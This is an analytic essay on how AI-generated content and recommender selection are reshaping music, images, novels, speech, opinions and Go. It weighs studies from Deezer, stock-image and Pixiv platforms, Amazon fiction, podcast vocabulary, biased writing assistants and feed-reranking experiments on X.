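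OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March 2026, and the app stopped working on 26 April. The company wanted the computing power for coding tools and business customers. Sora was costing about a million dollars a day, or one or two dollars per user. Meta's advertising revenue at the end of 2025 was about 18 cents a day per daily user. Even a popular feed would have struggled to pay for itself at Sora's cost, so the closure reflects the price of generating video in early 2026 as much as what people like to watch.

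Sora's users may not have lost interest in AI video, either. According to Sacra's investment research note *Why Sora failed*, people mostly watched such videos on Instagram and TikTok, which already had large audiences. Sora also did not fully merge production and selection, because people still decided which videos to make and typed the descriptions. In October 2026, *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* ("OpenAI reportedly plans to 'revive' Sora"; 杨, 2026) summarised a report that OpenAI was negotiating to pass the model to a start-up, which would turn it into a tool for professional film-makers. The model would then go back to being used only for production.

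Meta had launched a similar feed, Vibes, in its Meta AI app a few days before Sora appeared. CNBC's *Meta's AI app has seen growth soar since launch of Vibes* (2025) reported a jump in downloads, though the app still trailed Sora. In PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*, Meta's managers said users were coming back and usage was growing each week. They said people had generated more than 20 billion images, but that figure covers all of Meta's tools. In January 2026, Meta said the number of people generating media in Meta AI each day had tripled in a year.

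These figures show that many people like making things with AI, but not whether they want to watch what strangers have made with it. Machine production seems to have reached a larger audience on Meta's apps by altering human videos. According to Meta, hundreds of millions of people a day watch videos that AI has dubbed into their language. People still make these videos and the recommender chooses which to show, while AI supplies the voice.

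### Songs for an audience of one

Adorno complained that millions of people heard the same few songs, or songs so alike that the difference hardly mattered. Taken to its limit, the loop between production and selection leads to what looks like the opposite, a song composed to suit one person's taste and heard only by that person.

The persuasion experiments are the best evidence of how much tailoring a message to one person helps, and the gain was small. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and explanation of it, and in some versions personal details such as age and party. This increased persuasion by 0.4 percentage points on average, and by less than one point in every version. Training and prompts that worked on people in general added several times more. In politics, at least, a company trying to change minds would do better to find an argument that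 works on most people than to write a different one for each person.

That comparison probably understates the value of personal content. Even the chatbots given no background information replied to what each participant wrote. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, and some of that advantage may come from answering each person's objections. A social media company also knows far more about its users than their age and party. And personalization may matter more for music than for political persuasion, since few songs please both a jazz lover and a metal fan, but a good statistic can persuade both.

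Limited data and high costs make it hard to tailor a song or film to one person. A listener can react to perhaps a few hundred items a day, and the best of 100 random items is only about 2.5 standard deviations above average. To do better, the system has to learn from other people's reactions, which pulls each person's music towards what pleases many. A viewer would also have to pay the full cost of a film that nobody else sees, instead of sharing it with millions of others. Content for one person should therefore spread first where it is cheapest to generate, which for now means text.

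Production and selection have already merged in conversations with AI characters. Kommers and Holtzman cite an estimate from August 2025 that Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, had 20 to 28 million monthly users, more than half of them under 25. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers that year, 73% had used an AI companion, and the most common reason was that it was entertaining. One popular character, Guy Best Friend, described in his profile as "overprotective, sarcastic, funny", had 95 million interactions. Users could each have a different conversation with the same character, a tall young man with a deep voice.

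Guy Best Friend is consistent with both predictions, because "the same" can mean that people receive one identical item or that they receive different items that resemble one another. Making content for one person reduces the first kind of sameness but can increase the second, if everyone's items come from one model that has learned what usually works. Adorno's pseudo-individualisation, surface variety that hides a standard product, describes this arrangement better than it described jazz. A company no longer needs a label such as "swing" or "sweet" to make listeners feel that a song is theirs, because each listener actually gets a different song.

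The older critics assumed that everyone could hear a hit song. A reviewer could attack it, a parent could object to it, and Adorno could count the bars in its chorus. Recommenders made each person's sequence of songs private, but anyone could still look up the songs. If a system composes an item for one person and then discards it, nobody else can examine it unless the company keeps a record and gives them access.

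Users of OpenAI's short-lived Sora made videos of Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and Mister Rogers doing outlandish things. AP reports that OpenAI restricted such videos only after family estates and an actors' union protested. The families could complain because the videos were circulating publicly. If a system had made each video for a single viewer, the families might never have known about it.

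## Are human makers being removed, and what do they lose?

AI can cost human makers their influence only if it takes over some of what they did. The French streaming service Deezer publishes some of the clearest figures on this, because it has used software to detect AI-generated music since the beginning of 2025. In early 2025 it received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (The Star, 2026). By October 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, according to the company's own announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). On peak days these tracks made up more than half of all uploads.

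Fully AI-generated music gets little listening on Deezer. It accounts for only 1–3% of streams, and the company found that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue. In these cases, someone was faking plays to collect royalties.

The 1–3% figure is weaker support than it looks for the view that unheard songs change nothing. Deezer keeps every AI track it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) gives this as the reason so few people hear them. The figure therefore shows how machine-made music does when a service refuses to promote it. It is also low because the uploads are all new, while the streams include decades of older songs, and most new human songs get few plays too. A fairer comparison would use AI's share of the plays that go to new releases, which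 Deezer doesn't give.

Deezer says its detector misses about two in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000. But Michigan Public (2025) reported that the tool could detect only songs from certain generators, as its developers acknowledged, so people could get around it. A song with a human singer and a generated backing track also may not count as fully AI-generated.

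### Uploads or attention

Sahoo's Cultural Human Influence Index shows how much depends on what one counts. Its production score for a country is:

production score = 1 − Σ (α_d × A_d)

A_d is AI's share of the time people spend on one kind of culture, d, such as music or novels. The weight α_d reflects how much that kind matters to the community, and the weights add up to 1. If music were the only kind, Deezer's figures would give these scores:

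| What is counted | AI share | Production score |
|---|---|---|
| New uploads on peak days | Over 50% | Under 0.50 |
| All streams | 1–3% | 0.97–0.99 |
| Streams without the fraudulent ones (at 2025 rates) | About 0.2–0.5% | About 0.995–0.998 |

Sahoo's definition uses attention, so the official score would be close to the middle row. The choice matters because Sahoo wants regulators to investigate whenever a score falls by more than a set number of points within 12 months. AI's share of uploads to Deezer rose from about 20% in August 2025 to over 50% at its peak in June 2026. A score based on uploads would have fallen by about 30 points and triggered an investigation, while the attention score would hardly have changed.

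The index's selection score could move the other way. It measures the share of curation decisions, weighted by audience, in which a person has the authority to override the software and does so often enough. Deezer's software has automatically excluded tens of millions of AI tracks so far. This protects human musicians' share of listening, but it could count as a loss of human control over selection.

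None of the index's four scores counts human makers, so the production score could be 0.98 even if half of them had given up. Finding out what happened to them requires data on people who sell their work.

### A marketplace that let AI in

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a stock-image platform where businesses, bloggers and journalists buy pictures by subscription. In December 2022 the platform announced that it would accept AI-generated images if sellers labeled them, and the policy took effect about six months later. For legal reasons, the platform did not allow AI images of real brands, so a search for "tennis ball" could bring up AI images while a search for "Chanel" could not.

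This gave Goldberg and Lam a control group. They compared about 1,400 ordinary search terms with 395 brand names, before and after the change, assuming that anything else affecting the platform would affect both groups. The sample covered 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists. Every image cost the same, and search results were not personalised. The platform's ranking formula is secret and could have changed, but few studies come closer to isolating a change in production from changes in selection.

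After AI images arrived, the number of new images each month rose by 119% compared with the brand-name markets, and the number of active sellers rose by 88%. But people uploaded 20% fewer images made without AI, and 22% fewer sellers offered such images in a given month. The study's introduction and a Stanford summary, *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025), both give the increase in new images as 78%, but that is the estimate on a logarithmic scale, which converts to 119% (e^0.786 ≈ 2.19).

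Buyers did not avoid the AI images, although they could see the labels and filter by them. Converted in the same way, the estimates show total sales rising by about 48% and sales of non-AI images falling by about 32%. These figures are less certain, because Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold but not when, so they assumed that each sale came in the image's first month. When they used a more realistic spread of dates, the growth in total sales shrank to about 13% while the fall in non-AI sales came to about 34%, so the loss to human sellers is better established than the gain to the market.

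Goldberg told Stanford that competition had worked as one would hope: "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave." The average quality of non-AI images rose, judging by a model that predicts from an image's content whether it will sell. But sales of non-AI images also became concentrated among fewer sellers, which Goldberg and Lam take as a sign that some of those who left had held a substantial share of the market.

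Some of them may also still be on the platform. A photographer who switched entirely to AI would disappear from the count of non-AI sellers, and the published totals don't separate these people from those who quit.

Evidence from Pixiv, a large site for anime- and manga-style art, suggests that few artists switched to AI, at least at first. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examines what happened on the site after the company behind NovelAI released an image generator in October 2022. Fewer than 0.5% of existing creators took up AI, so most of the AI images came from newcomers. A month after the release, 22% of new illustrations were AI-generated but only 4% of new comics, because the generator could not easily keep a character looking the same from one panel to the next. Kim and colleagues could therefore compare illustrators with comic artists.

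Illustrators who did not use AI uploaded 10.1% fewer posts than they otherwise would have, and those who linked to a commercial page uploaded 14.3% fewer. The drop was larger among artists who drew characters popular with AI users. Viewers also bookmarked each illustration less often. This matters to artists who give away most of their pictures and make money from the few viewers who subscribe.

The most exposed illustrators also changed what they drew. They used fewer of the descriptive tags common on AI posts and spread their work over more franchises. Someone who had drawn only Pokémon, for example, might start drawing Naruto as well. These artists were still working, but AI output was influencing their choice of subject.

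Broader statistics on artists' incomes show less damage. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, by Christos Makridis, found little evidence that earnings fell through 2023 in the American artistic occupations most exposed to language models, though the evidence on employment was more mixed. Those data end early, and a photographer's total income can hold steady even when sales on one website collapse.

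### Novels that readers can't identify

Nobody kept AI-written novels out of Amazon's rankings, so they contrast usefully with the songs on Deezer. For *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the full text of 14,419 self-published novels through an AI detector and matched the novels with daily sales. The books came out between January 2023 and March 2026, with no disclosure of whether they contained AI text.

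Books in which the detector flagged more than a quarter of the text made up 20% of the titles and 12.1% of the sales around the time of their release. Their share of all sales in the sample grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. By the end of the period, they also made up 31% of new arrivals in the top 25 of their genres.

AI novels' share of sales on Amazon is thus roughly ten times AI songs' share of streams on Deezer. Books and songs differ in many ways, and the sample of novels leaves out older books; including them would lower AI's share. Still, much of the difference probably comes from Deezer labelling AI tracks and refusing to recommend them. How much machine production displaces human work depends heavily on how the people who control selection respond to it.

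Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the AI books reduced other authors' earnings. One of their comparisons is weak. They report that the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only 9-fold. But the sample starts empty in January 2023 and then fills with ageing books, which usually sell less than new ones, so revenue per title would probably have fallen even without AI.

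Their better comparison counts only sales up to 90 days after each book's release. In seven of eight genres, books with no AI text earned less if they came out in 2025 than if they came out in 2023. The exception was fantasy, horror and the supernatural, where earnings rose by 35% and AI text had spread latest and least. The pattern fits their explanation, though genres differ in other ways and readers' tastes may have changed.

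The study also shows that human production is hard to measure. Another 17% of the novels contained some AI text, but no more than a quarter of their text. Human novels made up about 88% of sales around release if those are counted as human, and 72% if they aren't.

### The people behind AI items

Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, told Michigan Public that the company had wondered whether AI music was a new scene or something young people were taking up. In 2025 it had found neither, and much of what it detected was essentially spam. A fraudster who uploads thousands of tracks and plays them with fake accounts doesn't need anyone to like them or even hear them. The people behind this music are not musicians in any useful sense, and they use the tracks mostly to collect money.

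Others do want an audience. In April 2026 "Celebrate Me", a song by IngaRose made with the music generator Suno, reportedly reached number one on the US iTunes chart. MusicRadar's *Daily deliveries keep increasing* points out that few people still buy songs there, so it is unclear how many sales this took. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite reports that a novelist known as Coral Hart released more than 200 romances under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies. The highest-earning byline in their data brought in $1.7 million from eight AI-assisted books, before Amazon's commission.

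Of 824 bylines that released a novel with substantial AI text, fewer than half (385) released another during the period observed. Of those 385, 287 published faster than before, and the most productive quarter released about 60% of the further books.

In all these cases somebody opened an account, chose what to publish and arranged to receive the money. None involves an AI system that decided on its own to release a work. So AI has not yet removed people from production altogether, but one person can now do what used to take dozens, and may never read the book. Someone who asks a model for 200 romances decides what they are about but has little control over any particular sentence.

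In the terms of Zhong and colleagues, that person is a substitute user. Complement users, who take AI's suggestions but do the work themselves, help their group more in the long run, yet substitution takes over in a single mixed population. The formula behind the model shows when this conflict arises. In a group of 1,000 people learning from a teacher with skill z:

average learner = z − α + 0.58β

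best learner = z − α + 7.5β

As before, α is how far learners typically fall short of the teacher and β is how widely their results vary. The average learner's result determines which approach spreads, and the best learner's result determines how fast the group progresses. Suppose that substitution halves both α and β, while complement use cuts α by 20% and β by 5%. The average learner then does better with substitution if α is more than about 0.9β, but the best learner does so only if α is more than about 11β. Between those values, each person has a reason to choose substitution, even though the group would progress faster with complement use.

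That range is wide, so the conflict doesn't depend on precise values. There is no conflict for a craft that is easy to copy but produces very varied results, with α below 0.9β. In that case, individuals also do better by writing their own essays.

Zhong and colleagues assume a single AI system whose effects never change, and they do not consider that people using AI might complete more rounds of learning in the same time. Their assumption that AI makes results more uniform is also open to question. On the stock-image platform, new images became slightly more varied after AI arrived, although those made without AI became less varied.

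The novels raise another difficulty, because rewards in the model depend on skill and not, as in a market, on sales. Books with substantial AI text sold worse per title than books without it, but an author who releases one every two weeks can still sell more overall. Books with only a little AI text sold about as well as the average. The share of AI text is only a rough guide to how an author worked, since a novelist who asks a chatbot for plot ideas but writes every word would appear to have used no AI.

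### What makers can withhold

Human makers can protest by stopping work, by refusing to allow particular uses of their work, or by adding something to it that the buyer did not ask for. The Writers Guild of America, the union of Hollywood's screenwriters, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Goldberg and Lam attribute the strike largely to opposition to generative AI, though pay and staffing were also in dispute.

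Under the contract that ended the strike, AI output could not count as a writer's literary material, so a studio could not use a machine's draft to reduce a writer's credit. Studios could not require writers to use AI, though writers could choose to if the company agreed. Studios also had to tell writers when material they gave them was AI-generated. Screen actors, who struck the same year, won rules on consent and payment for studios' use of digital copies of them.

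These terms concern who controls the tool more than whether anyone uses it. A screenwriter who can decline to use AI still decides what goes into the script. But such contracts expire, and writers then have to win the terms again with whatever bargaining power they have left. The contracts also bind only the companies that sign them. Someone who publishes a generated novel on Amazon has no agreement with a union, and the novelists who compete with that person have no employer to strike against.

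Makers who withdraw without an organisation can be replaced, as happened on the stock-image platform. In the six months after the platform announced its policy, before many AI images had arrived, uploads of non-AI images fell by about 14% compared with the brand-name markets. Some artists may have been protesting, and others may have seen no future in contributing. The platform went ahead either way, and newcomers using generators uploaded more than enough images to replace those lost.

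Makers may also be able to refuse to let developers train models on their work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) uses an economic model to compare two kinds of platform. One makes AI training a condition of taking part, and the other has to pay creators for it and let them opt out. In this model, creators end up better off financially when the platform has to pay, but the platform also raises the price of their work, and more customers turn to the AI-generated alternative.

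Payment can compensate a songwriter for lost sales but not for lost cultural influence, because it doesn't bring back listeners who might have taken up the songwriter's ideas. Creators also lose leverage over time if the platform keeps permanent rights to work it already has, because leaving then does less damage to the quality of its AI. The platform therefore has less reason to keep them happy.

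People can slip dissent into commercial work only if they take part in producing it. They can still do this with AI, since whoever writes the prompt can ask for a hostile song as easily as a flattering one, and a dissenter who could never have afforded an orchestra can now generate the sound of one. But when a company uses AI, fewer people work on each item, so fewer can object or add something of their own. The lasting conflict that Adorno saw between film artists and their employers can continue only if companies still employ artists.

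### Whether audiences will protect human makers

If makers can no longer stop production by walking out, they might still rely on listeners who want music made by people. Deezer (2025) commissioned the polling company Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults in eight countries in October 2025. Of those who used streaming services, 45% said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music. Among all respondents, 80% wanted clear labels, and 52% wanted such songs kept out of the main charts. In another survey, by the data company Luminate, interest in AI music fell between May and November 2025. About a third of people were indifferent, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026).

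Most listeners could not act on this preference by ear. In the Ipsos survey, people heard two AI songs and one human song, and 97% failed to tell them apart. That is worse than guessing, since about one in eight would have got all three right by tossing a coin for each song. Perhaps people assumed most of the songs were human, which was a reasonable assumption until recently.

A preference for human-made music has an effect only if somebody tells listeners what they are hearing. Deezer announced in October 2026 that subscribers would soon be able to exclude labelled AI music from their searches as well. Makridis (2026), in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, argues that if audiences value human-made work, credible proof of where it came from becomes economically important. Deezer's labelling gives human musicians an advantage, but that advantage depends on the company's detector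 and its willingness to keep using it.

Platforms may not stay willing to enforce labelling. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a platform that can require creators to label AI content, check for violations with imperfect software and punish those it catches. Viewers in the model value labelled AI content less, and the platform takes a share of the revenue, so labels that put viewers off also cost it money. As AI improves, the platform's most profitable policy changes from strict enforcement to partial checks and finally to leaving creators alone. If this is right, commercial labelling would fade just as listeners came to need it most. Laws could still require labels, but enforcing them would depend on imperfect detection.

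People's purchases may also differ from their survey answers. Customers of the stock-image platform bought AI images in large numbers, even though the images were labelled as AI. A business that needs a picture of a woman filling up her car probably doesn't care who made it. The same is probably true of much background music, but less so of a favourite singer. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, offer a theoretical model in which the market splits into an AI segment and a human one, with little of middling quality left. A preference for human work might then support well-known artists without helping the session players and illustrators whose jobs are easiest to replace.

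Even a strong preference for human music would not give musicians the collective say that striking writers have. Writers on strike decide together what they will refuse, whereas a listener who chooses human music supports whichever musicians the service presents, on whatever terms those musicians accepted. The musicians behind Perfect Fit Content played every note themselves, so their recordings would pass through Deezer's filter.

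## Does machine-made material change culture apart from how it is selected?

Deezer's and Amazon's figures show how much machine-made music and fiction people play or buy, but not whether spending a year with it changes how a person later speaks, thinks or composes, compared with spending the year with human work. A study that tests this has to vary whether a human or a machine made the work separately from how the work is selected.

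### An experiment with four groups

Suppose an app that plays music for studying assigned whole schools at random to four groups. Students in two of the groups would hear only human-made music, and students in the other two only machine-made music. In each pair, one group would get its tracks in random order and the other in an order that a recommender chose to prevent skipping. A year later, researchers would switch off the app, ask every student to make up a tune, and score each group for how varied its tunes were. If Y is a group's score:

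production effect = Y(machine, random) − Y(human, random)

selection effect = Y(human, ranked) − Y(human, random)

interaction = [Y(machine, ranked) − Y(human, ranked)] − [Y(machine, random) − Y(human, random)]

People who see machine production as a new threat should expect how the music is made to have a sizeable effect, while sceptics should expect almost only an effect of how it is selected. The interaction between the two effects would show whether ranking matters more or less when machines make the music. To test the argument that production and selection are merging, the app would also have to let its generator learn from listeners' skips.

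The random order matters because even a recommender that follows one rule would pick different kinds of track from two different collections. The app would assign whole schools rather than individual students because students hum tunes to one another. It would also have to hide who made the music, or tell only some of the students, because people may respond to the label as well as to the sound.

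None of the studies below includes all four groups. Han and colleagues suggest comparing recommenders designed for engagement with ones designed for diversity, and simulating societies in which generative models supply new ideas, but each of these proposals also varies only one factor.

### ChatGPT's vocabulary in human speech

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examines speech rather than writing, because someone who writes "delve" in an email may have pasted it from a chatbot. The latest analysis covers 824,634 podcast episodes published up to April 2026, after software screened out monologues and conversations that sounded scripted.

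To find out which words ChatGPT overuses, they had several GPT models polish abstracts, emails and essays that people had written before its release, and compared how often each word appeared before and after the polishing. "Delve" came at or near the top, and "showcase" and "meticulous" also scored highly. Yakura and colleagues then estimated how often podcasters would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared. They used a *synthetic control*, which is a weighted average of other words:

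expected use of "delve" = w₁ × (use of word 1) + w₂ × (use of word 2) + …

The weights add up to 1, and the researchers chose them so that the average followed "delve" closely in the years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They used comparison words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids.

Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44% higher than expected (margin of error 22% to 63%). The increase was around 30% in education and business podcasts, though the education figure could be due to chance. It was only 9% in a sample from all categories, and the share fell slightly in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their controls, 13 of them clearly. Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier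 dates and found no comparable change, which makes it less likely that ChatGPT had merely picked up a trend that had already begun.

Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024, then fell to 15% below the expected level in science and technology and 35% below it in the general sample. By then the press and social media had made the word known as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. People can evidently drop a trait that came from machines, at least once they recognise it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common than before, perhaps because fewer people connect them with AI.

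Podcasts can't show how the words got into people's speech, so Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people. Each played a picture-guessing game by text with a chatbot instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about its vocabulary.

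No recommender took part in the game, so the chatbot's words alone produced the effect. But the experiment varied only what the chatbot said, with no human player for comparison. Yakura and colleagues note that people pick up words from human conversation partners to a similar degree, which suggests that a human player would have had about the same effect. But a human player can't hold the same conversation with millions of people. In a simulation by Yakura and colleagues, one stubborn speaker at the centre of a network spread a word much further than an equally stubborn speaker placed at random.

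They compare this arrangement to early broadcasting. A radio announcer in 1941 was also one voice reaching a huge audience, so part of the effect comes from a few companies reaching everybody, which Adorno would have recognised. But radio listeners didn't answer the announcer, while people in the game learned the words by using them to get something done.

### Writing with a biased assistant

Picking up a chatbot's opinions matters more than picking up its word for a cup, which is fairly harmless. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (AIhub, 2023) describes an early experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with an AI writing assistant that favoured one side of an issue. Most users didn't notice the bias, and their own views moved towards the assistant's. The team found the same effect on a second topic.

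Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues followed this with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons while an autocomplete tool offered slanted suggestions. Their views moved about half a point towards the tool's position on a 1-to-5 scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the suggestions could influence even people who ignored them. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

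Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions in the study changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. A recommender could show someone a ready-made argument but couldn't finish that person's sentence. So at least some of the influence seems to depend on a system that generates text as the user writes.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation of how this works. People who write alone search their memories for something to say. With an AI assistant, they spend more of their effort judging and extending its suggestions. They can still reject each one, but they have less reason to come up with an alternative. If suggestions also influence writers who ignore them, rejecting them protects writers only partly.

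These experiments show what a company could do if it wanted to change its users' opinions, because the researchers slanted the assistant on purpose. They leave open whether an assistant that nobody had slanted would push everyone the same way. The surveys also came soon after the writing, when people may have wanted their answers to agree with what they had just written.

A human co-author with strong opinions might have a similar influence. The best evidence on this question comes from a simpler task. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw an AI's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed and 0.3% of those where it agreed. Interacting with a biased AI increased people's own bias more than interacting with other people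 did. The study attributes the difference partly to the AI, which exaggerated the bias in its training data, and partly to how people regard AI. This comparison comes close to changing the maker while holding selection fixed, although a judgement about faces is very different from a song or an opinion.

### Go after AlphaGo

Go also comes close to holding selection fixed, because the rules determine which moves succeed, and AlphaGo did not change them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021 in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. KataGo, a superhuman program, scored each move by comparing the player's chance of winning after it with the chance after the program's own choice. The researchers also looked in each game for the *novel move*, the first to produce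 a sequence that no earlier game in the records contained.

Leaving out adjustments for the player and the stage of the game, their estimate was:

quality = baseline + 0.60 × after − 0.61 × novel + 0.52 × after × novel

Here "after" is 1 for moves played once superhuman programs existed and 0 for earlier moves, and "novel" is 1 for the novel move and 0 for the others. Before these programs, a novel move scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, so trying something new was usually a mistake. Afterwards the gap was only 0.09 points, because familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by about 1.11.

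Players seem to have done more than memorise the programs' moves. The roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved, and so did players' replies when an opponent departed from the program's line. Moves 21 to 50 got better too, although by then almost every game had reached a position with no precedent to memorise. Players certainly did some copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites a steep rise since 2017 in how often people and an algorithm choose the same move.

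Other things also changed after 2016, including public interest in Go, so a before-and-after comparison needs a control group. *Computers and chess masters* describes one: players doing military service in the South Korean army had no access to the new software and didn't improve significantly, while players with access did.

The improvement in quality is well established, but the effect on variety was smaller and briefer than Shin and colleagues' results might suggest. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024, concentrating on the first two moves. To measure variety, he calculated the effective number of openings:

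effective number = exp(−Σ p × ln p)

In this formula, p is the share of games that begin with a given opening. Two equally popular openings give an effective number of 2, and the effective number approaches 1 if nearly everyone uses the same opening. The records contain 256 different openings, but most are so rare that the effective number is about 11.

The variety of openings reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory, and rose moderately after the programs arrived. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the pace of change soon fell back to its earlier level, and no new family of openings appeared. Japanese players in the early 1930s broke with tradition much more sharply, without computers. The two studies are compatible because Shin and colleagues counted new variations, while Beheim looked for new families of openings. There may also have been less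 to discover than players feared, since programs that learned without any human games came to play many of the openings people already used.

Beheim finds that openings since the Second World War varied most when players belonged to many small communities, and that variety declined as those communities merged into a few large ones. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the internet, by changing who played whom, may have affected the variety of openings more than superhuman programs did.

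Go isn't a clean test of machine production either, because players watch the programs' games but also use the programs to review their own. Marking a player's moves as good or bad is close to selection. If most of the benefit came from this marking, players might have improved nearly as much with a program that graded moves but never suggested any.

### Pictures and captions without people

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, linked two AI systems in a loop to see what they produce with no audience. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, drew a picture from a sentence. Another model, LLaVA, described the picture in no more than 50 words, and the generator drew a new picture from that description. Each run lasted 100 rounds. The researchers did 700 runs, which combined 100 starting sentences,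 chosen to be as different from one another as possible, with seven settings for how random the descriptions could be.

One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents before a military operation, passed through people reading in a library and ended with a luxurious room decorated in red. The other runs also drifted towards stock scenes such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, cities at night and palace interiors. A statistical method grouped the final descriptions into 12 clusters, and the researchers called the results "visual elevator music". More randomness made each step more erratic but did not stop the drift. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) brought the study to a wider audience in January.

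Nobody ranked, clicked on or skipped these pictures, so a system that generates pictures can favour some subjects over others before any recommender or audience is involved. Much of the tendency seems to come from the model that wrote the captions. In a further test with four image generators and four captioning models, the choice of captioning model explained 13.6% of the variation in how far the descriptions moved at each step, compared with 0.2% for the choice of image generator.

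Such habits appear even without a loop. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that a generator can return nearly the same picture for very different requests when it doesn't recognise the words. One of these defaults, which the researchers nicknamed "Lady-Birdhead", came back with only small variations. Asking for another style changed a default picture's look but not its subject, which is very close to what Adorno meant by pseudo-individualisation.

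The loop study is weaker evidence that machines are more conventional than people. The grouping method will divide any collection into clusters, so finding 12 of them reveals little about how alike the pictures were. The 50-word limit also forces the captioning model to leave out whatever is unusual. Hintze and colleagues cite classic experiments in which people also made stories and drawings simpler and more conventional as they passed them along a chain from memory. But they did not run a human chain under the same rules, so their results can't show whether the machines' output would have become generic faster than people's.

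The machines' tendencies also have a human history. Hintze said in Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* that the cause was probably the training data, because "the common denominator in those images is what we take pictures of". People had already chosen what to photograph and put online, and websites had selected what to show. Some of what looks like the generator's own tendency therefore comes from earlier selection, and even the random-order groups in the ideal experiment could not remove that influence.

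### Reranking what people wrote

Researchers can study selection by changing the order of posts while leaving the posts themselves alone. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment of this kind on X during the 2024 American election campaign. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds as they scrolled. A language model identified posts that combined several kinds of partisan hostility or contempt for democratic norms. After three days of ordinary feeds, the extension spent a week moving such posts down some participants' feeds and adding more of them to others', while control groups saw their usual feeds.

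Participants then rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that Americans' feelings towards the other party normally take about three years to change that much. Both results are close to the threshold of statistical significance. Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the reranking did not significantly change how long participants spent there or how often they liked and reposted things.

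*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier experiment in which X's actual algorithm had a different kind of effect. In 2023, 4,965 American users spent about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one. The algorithm did not change how people felt about the parties. But among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

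Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. Likewise, if researchers took machine-made music away from listeners and saw no change, the music could still have shaped their taste earlier.

### What the comparison supports

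| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yakura and colleagues, picture game | The chatbot's choice of synonym | The task, with no ranked feed | Chatbot's word 58%, alternative 23% |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Slanted suggestions while writing | The topic, with no ranked feed | About 0.5 points on a 1–5 scale |
| Shin and colleagues | Superhuman programs became available | The rules of Go | Novel moves better by about 1.11 points |
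| Piccardi and colleagues | The place of hostile posts in the feed | The people writing on X | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder out of 100 |
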